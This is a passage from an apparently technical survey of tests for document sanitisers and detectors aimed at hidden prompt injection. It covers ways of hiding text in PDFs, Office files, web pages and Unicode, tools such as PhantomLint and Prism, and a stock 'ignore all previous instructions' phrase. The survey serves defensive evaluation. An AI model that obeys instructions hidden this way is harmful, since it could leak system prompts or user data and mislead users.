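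In *Getting Started with ATT&CK*, MITRE's Pennington, Applebaum and colleagues (2019) warn against reading too much into the colours. One rule is unlikely to cover a technique sufficiently, they advise, and "green doesn't mean done". Attackers carry out the same technique in different ways, which ATT&CK calls procedures, and existing rules may catch only some of them. In one of the guide's examples, a team writes a rule that looks for a password-stealing program by name, and the rule no longer fires after a colleague playing the attacker renames the program. The guide recommends recording low, some or high confidence instead of a tick, and running simulated attacks to check.

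Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined what the coverage score meant in commercial products that watch for attacks on individual computers. They concluded that two products covering the same technique did not necessarily detect the same threats. In their conference slides, they summarized the misreading they feared as "99% Coverage = 99% Secure".

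The study used rules from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic as they stood in October 2022. A technique counted as covered if the vendor had labelled at least one rule with it. The products covered 55%, 52% and 48% of the catalogue's 191 techniques. Splunk had 911 labelled rules and Elastic had 473, but Splunk covered only eight more techniques. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, while other techniques had one rule each, and all of these techniques counted equally in the score.

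Many of the rules were also low priority in practice. Splunk and Elastic give their rules risk scores, which help analysts decide which alerts to examine first. When Virkud and colleagues kept only the high-risk rules, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. A sanitiser's score can overstate protection in the same way if it counts filters that only log what they find.

Full coverage was also a poor goal. None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, and Virkud and colleagues read the catalogue's descriptions to find out why. For 21 of the 53, they judged that the suggested detection methods would not work well, often because ordinary activity would trigger them. Others involved equipment or websites that software on a computer cannot monitor. A vendor could raise its score by adding rules for these techniques, but the rules would mostly produce false alarms.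 A hidden-text filter has a similar problem with reading-order gaps.

The labels were inconsistent. Virkud and colleagues found 37 named threats, such as particular malware or attack groups, for which at least two products had dedicated rules. Only nine of these threats had dedicated rules in all three products, and the vendors generally assigned those rules different technique labels. The labels were often all reasonable, but an analyst could draw different conclusions about the same threat depending on the product. Similarly, if one sanitiser vendor classed one-pixel text as tiny text and another classed it as undisplayed text, their scores for those families would not be comparable.

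MITRE has since proposed a more detailed measure. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) divides each technique into implementations, which are behaviourally different ways of carrying it out. For instance, an attacker can schedule a task on Windows through the command line or by editing the registry. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules can detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8. This is close to recall within a technique, and it too depends on someone's list of variants. MITRE compiled its list with help from a language model. MITRE's calculator works out the fraction by analysing the rules, without running any attacks. A matrix of test files has the advantage of recording what the filter did with real files.

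Feffer scores the quality of detection separately from coverage, using robustness (how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal a rule looks for) and precision (how well that signal separates attacks from normal activity). A filter that looks for the exact colour code of white is less robust than one that compares the text's colour with what is behind it, though both catch the standard white-text file. The coverage formulas leave out precision, so a sanitiser that deleted all the text in every document would have a coverage of 100%.

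## One marked test file per technique in PDFs

The simplest way to fill the PDF column of a results matrix is to build one small file for each hiding technique. Each file contains a short visible text and one canary hidden with that technique alone. The tester checks an image of the page to confirm that the technique hid the canary, then searches the extractor's output to see whether the canary got through.

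Liu and Ming built a test set of this kind, with a one-page PDF for each of the 25 gaps they had derived from the PDF specification. Each canary is meaningless and appears in only one file, so a canary in the output always identifies one technique. The reading-order and font-decoding files have no hidden text to mark, so for those they checked the output for a predicted error in the visible text, such as CAB where the page shows ABC.

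They sorted the output for each file into four categories: the canary, the visible text, the predicted error, or a dropout. The visible text works as a control. If the extractor returns the visible text without the canary, it processed the file but left out the hidden part. If it returns neither, it failed on the file, and the tester learns nothing about how it treats hidden text.

Each file uses only one technique, so a failure has only one likely cause. Because the canary is meaningless, the payload's wording doesn't affect the result. The tester also doesn't need a language model, whose answers may vary from run to run. However, the files are unlike real documents. They don't show what happens when an attacker combines two techniques, hides a whole paragraph instead of a short string, or puts the payload on page 80 of a report. They also don't show whether a model would act on the text.

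### Twenty-five files in 16 programs

Liu and Ming ran the 25 files through 16 programs. Ten of these can display a PDF and extract its text. They include the commercial readers Adobe Acrobat, Foxit and PDF Expert, and open-source software such as Pdfium, the PDF engine in Google Chrome. The other six are pipelines that turn PDFs into text for other software: PyPDF, PDFMiner, LlamaParse, OpenDataLoader, Docling and Unstructured.

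For the ten programs with a display, they compared the text each program extracted with the same program's image of the page. They checked the images first with OCR and then inspected every one by eye. An exposure therefore means that a single program showed a harmless page but extracted different text. If they had compared all ten with one reference viewer, a difference in how two programs draw a page could have been mistaken for a gap between text and image. For the six pipelines, they checked only whether the text contained the canary or the predicted error.

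Acrobat exposed the fewest of the 25 gaps, with nine, and Pdfium exposed the most, with 22. The pipelines ranged from 10 for LlamaParse to 20 for PyPDF. The table below totals the results by family, counting each pair of gap and program once and including dropouts.

| Family | Exposed in the ten programs with a display | Exposed in the six pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 17 of 30 (57%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
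| Hidden text | 92 of 110 (84%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| Reading order | 14 of 30 (47%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| Font decoding | 35 of 80 (44%) | 23 of 48 (48%) |
| Total | 158 of 250 (63%) | 93 of 150 (62%) |

Hidden text got through most often. All ten programs with a display returned text of almost no size, fully transparent text and text squeezed sideways. Only three returned text placed below the page. With the other seven, a filter for off-page text would probably have had nothing to catch, so a tester who counted the missing text as a catch would be crediting the filter for the extractor's behaviour.

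Whether the semantic overrides worked depended on which features a program supports. One file gives a font a table with the wrong letters, and seven of the ten programs and all six pipelines followed the table. The other two files use the replacement text that PDF provides for accessibility, which five of the ten programs and none of the pipelines returned. Better support for accessibility therefore makes a program more exposed to this trick.

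Acrobat's text export failed on several of the font files. Those results were dropouts, so its nine exposures do not mean that it handled the other 16 files correctly.

The results can also depend heavily on the choice of a single file. Two of the files use the same font trick, one with a three-letter word and the other with four letters. The first caused an exposure in four of the 16 programs and the second in 14. Liu and Ming attribute the difference to how the files are constructed. A tester who had only the three-letter file would have concluded that most of these programs handle the trick correctly.

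The same files can help a tester narrow down which extractor a service uses. Liu and Ming combined four of the gaps into one four-page PDF, and each of the 16 programs returned a different set of strings. For a commercial service, they treat a match as evidence of the type of extractor but not proof of the exact program, because the service may clean up or split the text before the tester sees it.

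### OpenDataLoader's filters

OpenDataLoader was the only publicly available extractor in the panel that advertised filters against prompt injection. The project page for its LangChain add-on lists filtering of hidden text, off-page content and invisible layers. The main package's documentation describes four filters that users can switch off individually. Liu and Ming tested the default configuration. The next table matches the 11 hidden-text gaps in their results to the four filters by name only.

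| Filter in the documentation | Gaps it might be expected to catch | Suppressed | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny text | Almost no size; zero height; squeezed sideways | First two | Squeezed sideways |
| Hidden layers | Switched-off layer | Yes | None |
| Off-page text | Text below the page | No | Text below the page |
| Hidden text | White; transparent; unpainted; covered; clipped away; used as a stencil | None | All six |

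White text, the most common hiding technique, got through, and so did off-page text, which the project page mentions by name. These misses occurred with the default settings. A filter that is off by default would produce the same result as one that doesn't work, so the software might catch this text with other settings.

The remaining three exposures came from the font with the wrong letter table and the two- and three-column files. No hidden-text filter could have caught them. Liu and Ming also mention font-decoding gaps among the exposures that got past OpenDataLoader's filters, but the exposures they name from the other families already add up to the reported total of 11.

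Both column files are debatable failures. The project page advertises correct handling of multi-column layouts, which normally means reading down the first column before starting the second. But Liu and Ming expect a person to read the two-column test file across the rows, as in a table. The test would therefore record an exposure even if the software recognised the columns and read down them, as it should on a newspaper page.

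OpenDataLoader did not expose 14 of the gaps, but only the three listed as suppressed in the table look like catches by a filter. The other 11 were the two files with replacement text, a short reading-order test and the eight font-decoding files, several of which produced a dropout or an error.

Two outputs that Liu and Ming recorded from OpenDataLoader's LangChain loader show why a dropout must not count as a catch. The loader returned only the visible code from the file with the code LARK-27 and its hidden suffix. It returned nothing from a file with the three-letter font trick, even though that file contained no hidden text for a filter to remove. A search for the predicted error would find nothing in either case, but in the second the model would also have lost the text on the page.

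Even the three apparent catches need a second run with the filters off. Some extractors skip text in switched-off layers without any filter, and only six of the ten programs with a display exposed a gap between displayed and extracted text. OpenDataLoader's filters have separate switches, so a tester could check the layer filter on its own.

### How PhantomLint compares text with the page

A test with meaningless canaries would give PhantomLint a score of zero, because it ignores hidden text that doesn't resemble an instruction. Murray therefore hid short instructions in his test files. For a PDF, the tool works as follows:

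1. It removes the boundary that tells viewers which part of the page to show, enlarges the outer page boundary and turns on every layer. Without this preparation, the extraction library would skip some off-page text and any text in a switched-off layer.
2. It divides the text into blocks. A block is ideally the smallest continuous piece of text whose position on the page the software can calculate accurately.
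3. It moves a window along each block and uses a small language model to measure how closely the words in the window resemble ten stock phrases. It joins neighbouring matches into one suspicious passage.
4. If a block contains a suspicious passage, it cuts the block's area out of an image of the page and runs OCR on it.
5. It lists the words that are in the block but missing from the OCR result, and joins neighbouring ones into passages.
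6. It reports a hidden prompt if a missing passage overlaps a suspicious one.

The image in step 4 presumably shows the page as a viewer would, without the changes from step 1. Otherwise the OCR software would also read the off-page text on the enlarged page, and nothing would be missing.

Suppose a block contains the visible sentence "The reviewers were positive about the data" and, in white, the words "give a positive review". OCR returns only the visible sentence. The words "give", "a" and "review" are missing from the OCR text, but "positive" is not, because the visible sentence also contains it. The tool still reports the passage because the missing words include at least one suspicious word. The area compared has to be as small as possible, because all four words might appear somewhere on a whole page, and then none would be missing.

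The comparison has a precedent in the detection of cloaking, where a website gives search engines different content from what visitors see. Murray points to earlier work that compared the page a web crawler receives with the page in a visitor's browser.

PhantomLint flagged the hidden instruction in all 26 synthetic files, which were 16 PDFs and 10 web pages. The PDFs were nonsense scientific papers in one or two columns, and the web pages were very simple. Together, the files used all nine of the study's hiding methods.

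The perfect score is good evidence that the OCR comparison works on those methods. It is much weaker evidence for step 3, because the hidden instructions were nearly the same as phrases on the tool's list. Most of the ten phrases concern peer review or hiring, such as a request for a positive review or a statement that a candidate is well qualified. A hidden sentence giving a false price would match none of them closely, so the tool would never run OCR on it. Murray also tried replacing the list with LLM Guard, a library for detecting prompt injections, but found it less accurate.

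Murray presents the comparison as working however an author hides the text. That is true of steps 4 to 6, but the tool can compare only text it has already extracted. He had to add step 1 because the extraction library would otherwise have skipped text hidden in certain ways. If the library also skips text hidden by another technique, that technique would need its own preparation step, and testing with these 26 files would not reveal that.

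### PhantomLint on real documents

Murray also collected 119 real documents containing instructions to language models. He began with 18 preprints in which another researcher had reported hidden prompts, 17 of which were still online. He found the rest through Google, by searching for phrases common in such prompts and excluding documents that contained the word "prompt". He then opened each document and looked where the instruction should have been. He could not see it in 113 of them, and it was in plain view in the other six.

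The 113 documents with hidden instructions were 65 CVs, 42 preprints, three blog posts, two theses and a book chapter. PhantomLint detected all of them and flagged none of the six with visible instructions. A document counted as detected if any flagged passage overlapped the hidden instruction. Murray warns that the tool may not find the whole instruction, because it compares individual words. This matters little if the tool only alerts a person, but a sanitiser that deleted only the flagged words could leave part of the instruction behind.

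Murray's search method may make detection look easier than it is. His search phrases resembled the tool's own list, and one of them, an order to ignore all previous instructions, was on that list word for word. Google could also return only documents whose hidden text it had extracted. The sample was therefore unlikely to include documents with unfamiliar wording, or with text hidden in a way that Google's software does not read. The instructions were not all independent of one another, since some were identical to the default text of a public tool for hiding prompts in CVs. The Wilson interval for 113 detections out of 113 is 97% to 100%, but it applies at most to documents that the same searches would find.

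The six visible instructions are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. With no false alarms in six documents, the true rate for such documents could be as high as 39%.

For a larger test of false alarms, Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted by the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The tool flagged three, which he checked and found to be false alarms. In two, the OCR software had failed to read characters outside the English alphabet. The third had a long passage deliberately set in very small print. In all three, the unreadable text was next to words that resembled a phrase on the list.

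The false alarm rate is 3 in 3,257, or 0.09%, with a Wilson interval of 0.03% to 0.27%. It is low partly because the tool compares only suspicious passages. Without that restriction, any paper with foreign names or tiny figure labels could trigger a false alarm. A longer phrase list would catch more kinds of payload, but it would also send more harmless text to OCR and probably cause more false alarms.

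Murray chose these papers because ICML's organisers had reported finding hidden prompts in accepted papers. PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them. The test cannot show which happened, because nobody had separately established which published files contained a hidden prompt.

PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 MacBook Pro, and 44 seconds per document on the 119 real documents, many of which were one- or two-page CVs. At 68 seconds each, checking all 3,257 papers one after another takes about 62 hours. A conference could run that once a year, but someone waiting for a chatbot to respond to an uploaded paper would notice a delay of about a minute.

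### Testing a scanner on its authors' own files

Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that avoids rendering and OCR. It reads the file's internal structure and flags anything that can make the text differ from the page, such as replacement text, unpainted letters, a switched-off layer or an incomplete font description. It does not analyze what the words mean. On academic papers it took less than 0.3 seconds per file on average, while drawing the pages and running OCR on them took more than 20 seconds on the same hardware.

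The scanner triggers on all 25 test files. This result is circular, because Liu and Ming found the gaps, built the files and wrote a rule for each gap. It confirms that each rule works on the example they designed it for, but it can't be used to estimate how often the scanner would catch a technique they hadn't thought of, or a different version of one they tested.

The circularity also makes it unfair to compare the scanner with OpenDataLoader. The scanner flagged all 11 hidden-text files and OpenDataLoader's filters suppressed three, but OpenDataLoader's developers did not write their filters around these files. A buyer can learn more from OpenDataLoader's lower score because it comes from an independent test.

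PhantomLint's 26 files have a milder version of the same problem. Murray wrote both the tool and the test, but he did not write a separate OCR rule for each technique, so catching one is better evidence that the tool can catch the others. A stronger test of either tool would use files made by someone who had not seen its rules, and the developers would have to finish the rules before seeing the files. The files should include several versions of each technique and some techniques missing from the developers' list.

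Liu and Ming also tested the scanner on ordinary documents they had not made, which avoids this circularity. They took 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers, and counted how many triggered at least one rule in each family. Among the web PDFs, the rate ranged from 0.24% for font decoding to 1.53% for reading order. Among the papers, it was 0.11% for hidden text, 3.08% for reading order and nearly 7% for font decoding. Multi-column layouts and unusual fonts, both common in papers, probably explain much of the difference.

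They separately counted high-confidence findings, in which the structure directly changes the extracted text or closely matches one of the 25 gaps. For hidden text, the rate fell to 0.28% of the web PDFs and 0.04% of the papers, or about two papers. Neither collection had a high-confidence reading-order finding. A high-confidence finding describes only the file's structure and does not show that anyone intended an attack. But a collection of public papers may include a few genuine hidden prompts, and two or three would account for every high-confidence hidden-text finding among the papers.

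The conference reviewers who accepted Liu and Ming's paper objected that its rules are rigid. PhantomLint scores how similar text is to the phrases on its list, so in principle a user could require a closer match, which would reduce false alarms but increase misses. Liu and Ming's scanner has no such adjustment. The reviewers added that a PDF may contain a structure the scanner flags without being risky to give to a model, which could make the scanner unsuitable for some applications.

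## Marked test files for Office documents, web pages and plain text

Liu and Ming's 25 test files are all PDFs. A tester needs new files for every other format, because hiding text in a spreadsheet or a web page relies on different features of the file, and extractors usually read each format with different code. In *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the extractor Unstructured exposed 10 of 12 mechanisms in Excel workbooks but only one of eight in Word documents. A tester who saw only the Word result would have badly underestimated this extractor's risk with spreadsheets.

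### The 2025 study of data loaders

Castagnaro and colleagues provide an earlier baseline for Word, HTML and PDF files. They tested 19 attack techniques against five data loaders, the components that read files into a retrieval system. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model. Across 357 scenarios, the attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time.

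Some techniques add text that a reader cannot see, which the study calls content injection. Others spoil the extraction of visible text, for example by putting invisible characters inside words, so a success did not always mean that hidden text came through. The remaining 25.6% is not a coverage figure either, because these tests measured loaders, not a sanitiser.

The total of 357 scenarios is hard to reconstruct from the other numbers. Testing every technique in every format with every loader would give only 19 × 3 × 5 = 285 scenarios, so the total must also include variants of some techniques or several settings for some loaders. The 74.4% rate doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 357, since 265 gives 74.2% and 266 gives 74.5%. It may instead be an average of the rates for separate groups.

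The exact meaning of the average is unclear, but results varied widely between techniques. According to *Enterprise AI Security Analysis*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI.com, malicious fonts and look-alike letters succeeded every time, while text in metadata mostly failed. The metadata text probably failed because the loaders never return those fields, so changing the loader could reverse the result.

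Some of these tests are difficult to repeat with the study's public code, Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*. The toolkit can make zero-size and transparent text, but its generators for background-coloured text, off-page text and metadata are still placeholders. It also includes a scanner that, according to the documentation, can detect zero-width characters, look-alike letters, added accents and marks that change the direction of text. The documentation does not list text hidden by styling as detectable.

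Other tests on Word files were narrower. Liu and colleagues mention one study that tried four injection techniques on language models grading student work, and another that used white text in a Word file to change chatbots' peer-review recommendations. Neither examined Excel or PowerPoint files.

### Twenty-one mechanisms in Office files

Side Liu and Jiang Ming, who wrote the PDF study, used a similar method in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, which they wrote with three colleagues. The team had a language model search the specification of Office Open XML, the format behind .docx, .xlsx and .pptx files, for differences between the Office view and the extracted text. The search produced 639 candidates, and the team obtained working test files for 542 of them.

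Each file held two unique strings. One was in the content that Office should display, and the other, the canary, was in a place or value that only an extractor should read. A script opened each file in Microsoft Office and took a screenshot, and a model checked that the first string was visible and the canary was not. At least one of 13 extractors returned the canary from 163 of the 412 files that passed this check. After removing 104 duplicates and 38 files outside the study's scope, Liu and colleagues had 21 mechanisms. They then built each mechanism into ten files based on excerpts from real financial reports, and each extractor gave the same result for all ten files with a given mechanism.

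| Format | Mechanisms | Extractors | Exposures | Mechanisms exposed by a single extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | 12 | 8 | 76 of 96 (79%) | 7 to 12 |
| Word | 8 | 9 | 31 of 72 (43%) | 1 to 6 |
| PowerPoint | 1 | 6 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0 or 1 |

The list includes only mechanisms that at least one extractor exposed, so these shares are higher than they would be across all the features the researchers tried.

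Whether an extractor returned the canary depended mostly on where the canary was in the file. At least two-thirds of the extractors for a given format returned canaries in ordinary content, such as a cell in a hidden row, but no more than a third returned canaries elsewhere, such as in an image description or the address behind a link. Excel keeps hidden and visible cells in the same grid, so an extractor that reads the grid tends to return both. Word stores text in more kinds of structure, and extractors differ in which ones they read.

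What an extractor returns can depend on its version, output format and reading mode. Version 3.10 of pandoc, a document converter, returned a text box placed off the page, but version 3.8.3 did not. Pandoc also returned the address behind a link in Markdown output but not in plain text. The spreadsheet library openpyxl normally skipped a value stored underneath a merged cell, but returned it in the read-only mode intended for large sheets. A coverage figure for Office files therefore has to be reported with all three details.

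Liu and colleagues also identified the default extractors in 16 popular open-source AI projects. For Word files, Haystack uses python-docx, which exposed one of the eight mechanisms in their tests. LangChain uses docx2txt, which exposed five, and AutoGen uses markitdown, which exposed six. The projects may run different versions or settings from those tested, but the choice of Word extractor matters. Changing the Excel extractor would help less, because even the best one exposed seven of the 12 mechanisms.

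### One cell with two values

Liu and colleagues argue that a defence that strips only invisible text would miss most of their mechanisms. One of their examples is a spreadsheet cell containing a formula. An Excel file stores a formula with its last result, so that other software can read the value without calculating it. In the test file, the formula gives 57,299 but the stored result is 92,874. Excel recalculates when the user opens the file and shows 57,299. The extractor returns 92,874, so the model never receives 57,299.

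As with replacement text in a PDF, a hidden-text filter has nothing to remove here. The sanitiser would have to recalculate the formula, or at least warn that the stored result does not match it. All eight Excel extractors returned the false value, including LibreOffice, which can calculate formulas.

Whether such a filter misses "most" of the 21 mechanisms depends on what counts as invisible text. Three mechanisms hide text or the box around it: a Word passage marked as hidden, a Word text box off the page and a hidden PowerPoint shape. A filter for those alone would catch 3 of 21, or 14%. If it also removed hidden sheets, rows and columns, and the page header that Excel's normal view leaves out, it would catch nine, or 43%. A sanitiser that removed everything Office does not display could catch 17, or 81%, but it would also withhold image descriptions and link addresses that the model might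 need. The other four mechanisms, including the formula, attach a second value to something visible.

The list also lacks the most familiar techniques. Liu and colleagues excluded white text, tiny text and text under other objects because Office still draws them, and speaker notes because PowerPoint shows them in a separate pane.

Liu and colleagues suggest defences but did not build any. They propose raising an alert when a file uses a feature that is rare in ordinary files, and checking the content when the feature is common. They also suggest that extractors label each passage with the part of the file it came from, so the model could treat an image description differently from body text.

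### Canaries throughout the file

Li started from the extractors' source code instead of the specification. Office libraries can read text from many places in a file, and an ordinary search of the code misses most of them. For the PowerPoint library python-pptx, such a search found two kinds of XML element, while an analysis that accounted for how the library declares its elements found 179. Li then put canaries in places that can hold text, labelled each place as visible or invisible in the default view, and ran ten extractors on the files.

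The labels made it possible to count two kinds of error. An extractor could return a canary that a person would not see (an exposure) or drop one that a person would see.

| Format | Invisible places that at least one extractor returned | Number per extractor | Visible places that at least one extractor dropped | Number per extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 10 | 4 to 9 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
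| Word | 4 | 1 to 3 | 8 | 1 to 6 |
| Excel | 5 | 1 to 4 | 3 | 0 to 3 |

In Word files, python-docx returned text from only one of the invisible places, but it dropped text from six visible ones, including headers, footers and footnotes. A test that counted only exposures of hidden text would make it look like one of the safest choices. One of Li's files is a pump manual with the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, printed in the footer. An extractor that reads only the body omits this limit.

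Li found ten invisible places in PowerPoint files, while Liu and colleagues list one PowerPoint mechanism. Much of the difference comes from which view they treated as what a person sees. Li used the slide show, so speaker notes, hidden slides and text beside the slide all counted as invisible. Liu and colleagues used the editing window, where the user can normally access all three. Either choice is reasonable, depending on whether the person is watching the presentation or editing it.

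A search for canaries cannot detect changed values or order, so Li made separate files to test for those. One used the budget example, a cell that stores 1,000,000 and displays 1,000 dollars. Six of seven extractors returned the stored number, while Apache Tika returned the displayed one. In tests by Liu and colleagues, however, Tika returned the stored value of a cell whose number format replaced the number with fixed text instead of scaling it. Tika may support scaling formats but not fixed-text ones, or the two studies may have used different versions of Tika. A results matrix therefore needs separate rows for the two kinds of format.

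To test reading order, Li made a slide with four text boxes, A and B above C and D, and placed the right-hand box of each pair very slightly higher. Docling returned A B C D. Markitdown and Unstructured sorted strictly by height and returned B A D C. Python-pptx and Tika followed the order in which the file stored the boxes and returned C A D B. The same behaviour can reverse who indemnifies whom when three boxes read "Contractor indemnifies Client".

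Microsoft Word often stores a single word in several pieces. In the Word test, all six extractors joined the pieces "un" and "authorized" without a space. If "un" is hidden, the reader sees "authorized", but an extractor that includes hidden text returns "unauthorized", which means the opposite.

### Rebuilding what the reader sees

Li's defence, Prism, produces its own text from an Office file by following the specification's display rules. It collects the text from the relevant parts of the file, removes what the default view hides, applies number formats and puts the result in order. The rules depend on context. For example, Prism removes white text only if the page is white, and includes a footer only if the document uses it.

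The specification leaves some questions open, such as the reading order of the boxes on a slide. In these cases, Prism renders the file with two programs, LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look, and has a vision model read both images. If the two readings differ, Prism flags the passage as ambiguous. Li did not use images for everything because rendering is slow and can introduce errors. For example, one of the two programs displayed the 1,000-dollar budget incorrectly.

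Li tested the rule-based part of Prism on 28 new files, seven for each of the four mechanisms it handles. For every file, an ordinary extractor returned misleading text and Prism recovered what the reader sees. When three language models answered questions from the extracted text, they gave the false answer in all 84 trials with the ordinary extractor and in none of the 84 with Prism. In the Word and Excel canary files, Prism left out the text in all 17 invisible places. It also kept the text in all ten visible places in Word.

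These perfect scores are partly circular, as with Liu and Ming's scanner, but they are somewhat better evidence because Prism's rules implement a published standard and should work in any document that uses the same features. The rule-based part does not yet cover slide content in PowerPoint, or chart text and print headers in Excel. It also let through text half a point high, because the specification sets no size below which text counts as unreadable.

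The image comparison did well on a small set of 26 slide layouts. Prism recovered the reading order in all 14 layouts that had a single clear one. The two programs disagreed about one of the other 12, which had two fully overlapping boxes, and Prism flagged it.

Prism can replace an application's extractor or only check its output. Li ran the checking version on 193 harmless files, and it flagged five (2.6%, Wilson interval 1.1% to 5.9%). Several of the five contained a real difference, such as text beside the slide. To keep the number of flagged harmless files low, the checker ignores whole lines that appear in a different order, since people often add boxes to a slide out of order. This means it also ignores the reversed indemnity clause if each box is its own line. Only the version that replaces the extractor corrects the order.

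The rules take about half a millisecond per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown. Drawing and reading the images takes about 12 seconds. Since 99% of the presentations that Li sampled have several text boxes, PowerPoint users would nearly always have to wait.

### Web pages

PhantomLint's method of comparing a document's text with the rendered page worked on Murray's ten test web pages as well as on his PDFs. A filter written to catch a hiding technique in PDFs is harder to adapt to web pages, even when the technique has the same name. In a PDF, the drawing commands set the colour, size and position of the text. On a web page, several style rules may apply to the same words, and the browser decides which one takes effect. The result can also depend on the width of the window and on scripts that run after the page loads. A sanitiser that reads only the page's source has to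 compute that result itself. Testers should record the browser, the window size and whether scripts ran, because others may not be able to reproduce the rendered view without them.

Web pages can load their own fonts, and *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) describes tests of the font trick on such pages. A filter that checks only colour, size and position would not flag this text.

### Plain text and Unicode normalisation

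Li lists plain text, Markdown, CSV and JSON among the formats in which the viewer shows the characters as stored. This is true of ordinary letters but not of invisible Unicode characters, which can also appear in PDFs, Office files and web pages. A filter for invisible characters should therefore run on the text extracted from every format.

Many programs first apply Unicode normalisation, which turns different codes for the same text into one standard form. One form, NFC, combines a letter and a separate accent into one accented letter if Unicode has a code for it. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces stylistic variants, such as full-width letters and mathematical bold letters, with ordinary letters. This helps a search for injection wording find phrases written in those variants, but it does little against hidden text.

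| Characters | What NFKC does | Who needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width and mathematical letters | Replaces them with ordinary letters | East Asian typesetting, formulas |
| Cyrillic or Greek look-alikes of Latin letters | Leaves them | Writers of Russian, Greek and other languages |
| Separate accents | Combines them with the letter where a single code exists | Vietnamese and many other languages |
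| Zero-width non-joiner | Leaves it | Persian, some South Asian scripts |
| Zero-width joiner | Leaves it | Sinhala and other South Asian scripts, family and profession emoji |
| Zero-width space | Leaves it | Thai, Khmer and other scripts without spaces between words |
| Direction marks | Leaves them | Arabic or Hebrew mixed with Latin text |
| Tag characters | Leaves them | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales |

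Both invisible encodings described earlier, tag characters and pairs of zero-width characters, therefore survive normalisation. Unicode's NFKC_Casefold operation deletes most invisible characters, but it is meant for comparing names and also converts capitals to lowercase.

Deleting every invisible character damages ordinary text. In Persian, removing the zero-width non-joiner connects letters that should stay separate within a word. A family emoji splits into separate people, and the Welsh flag becomes a plain black one. A sanitiser can do less harm by checking the neighbouring characters. It could keep tag characters in the flags of England, Scotland and Wales and remove them everywhere else, and mark zero-width joiners between Latin letters as suspicious, since they are rarely needed there. A plain-text test set should include harmless examples of each of these uses, so that the results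 show any such damage.

Filters that search for known strings also have limits. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* reports a July 2026 test in which a string-matching sanitiser for tool descriptions caught four of eight techniques.

### Tested and untested combinations

In the table below, "tested" means that at least one published test file or result exists for that format and family, regardless of how well the software did. Where the entry is "none known", little-noticed work may still exist. According to the catalogue of Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for AI applications, the *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* benchmark also covers XML and Markdown, which such lists rarely include. The entry for fonts in Word is unclear because the OwnYourAI.com summary does not break down the success of malicious fonts by format.

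The most surprising gaps are white and tiny text in Excel and PowerPoint. An attacker needs no special knowledge to use either, but Liu and colleagues excluded them and Li seems to have tried them only in Word. A vendor who claims to cover white text in "Office documents" may have evidence only from Word files.

| Technique family | PDF | Word | Excel | PowerPoint | Web page | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
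| Matching colour or transparency | Tested | Tested | None known | None known | Tested | Not applicable |
| Tiny text | Tested | Tested | None known | None known | Tested | Not applicable |
| Off-page or covered text | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not applicable |
| Content switched off or marked as hidden | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not applicable |
| Fonts that show other letters | Tested | Unclear | None known | None known | Tested | Not applicable |
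| Stored value or text that differs from the one shown | Tested | Tested | Tested | None known | None known | Not applicable |
| Changed reading order | Tested | Tested | None known | Tested | None known | Not applicable |
| Comments, notes, descriptions and metadata | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not applicable |
| Invisible or look-alike characters | Tested | Tested | None known | None known | Tested | Tested |

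## Large generated test sets with matched harmless files

A set with one test file per technique can show which techniques a sanitiser misses, but not how often it misses each one. Such a set may also lack harmless files, which are needed to measure how often the sanitiser raises false alarms. A program that generates thousands of files can supply many examples of each technique as well as harmless files. A tester can then distinguish two detectors whose scores differ by a few percentage points, or train a new detector on some of the files and test it on the rest.

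Every generator leaves patterns in its files that aren't part of the attack. It might wrap each payload in the same phrase, or save injected files with different software from the harmless ones. A detector trained on these files can score well by learning the patterns instead of the attack, a failure known as shortcut learning. Testing on unseen files from the same generator doesn't expose the problem, because they contain the same patterns.

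Matched harmless files remove some of these shortcuts. The tester makes a harmless file and an injected file from the same base document, so they differ as little as possible. If both are the same invoice in the same font, a detector cannot separate them by topic or layout.

### What CrackedPDFs contains

Thienpreecha and Subramanian released CrackedPDFs in July 2026. It contains 29,322 PDFs from 4,983 base documents, with 9,774 injected files and twice as many harmless ones (19,548).

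The base documents are one-page handouts, memos, forms, notices, invoices and syllabuses. A program fills 14 templates with prepared snippets of text and varies the page size, margins, fonts, columns and tables. It rejects any document whose content duplicates an earlier one.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian made each injected file by copying a base document and adding a hidden instruction. Some instructions ask the model to reveal its system prompt or send data elsewhere, and others try to steer a summary. Each instruction came inside a fixed canary marker, worded like a system policy, with an identification number. A file passed validation only if the marker appeared in its raw content but not in the harmless copy, and if the rendered page hid the instruction as intended.

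How strict the comparison is depends on what the matched harmless files contain. Thienpreecha and Subramanian distinguish these files from clean originals, so the files presumably contain some harmless change, but the paper does not describe it. If the change is harmless hidden text, the files test whether a detector can tell an instruction from other hidden text. If the files are only re-saved copies, the test is much easier.

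The dataset has 23,766 files for training, 2,637 for validation and 2,919 for the final test. All versions of a base document went into the same part, because otherwise a detector trained on the harmless version of an invoice could have recognised the injected version by the few words that had changed.

### Results on the test files

The main detector combines features of the PDF's structure, such as counts of off-page and unpainted text, with the extracted text, with the markers removed. It caught 971 of the 973 injected test files and raised false alarms on 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones.

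Thienpreecha and Subramanian summarise each detector with the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms:

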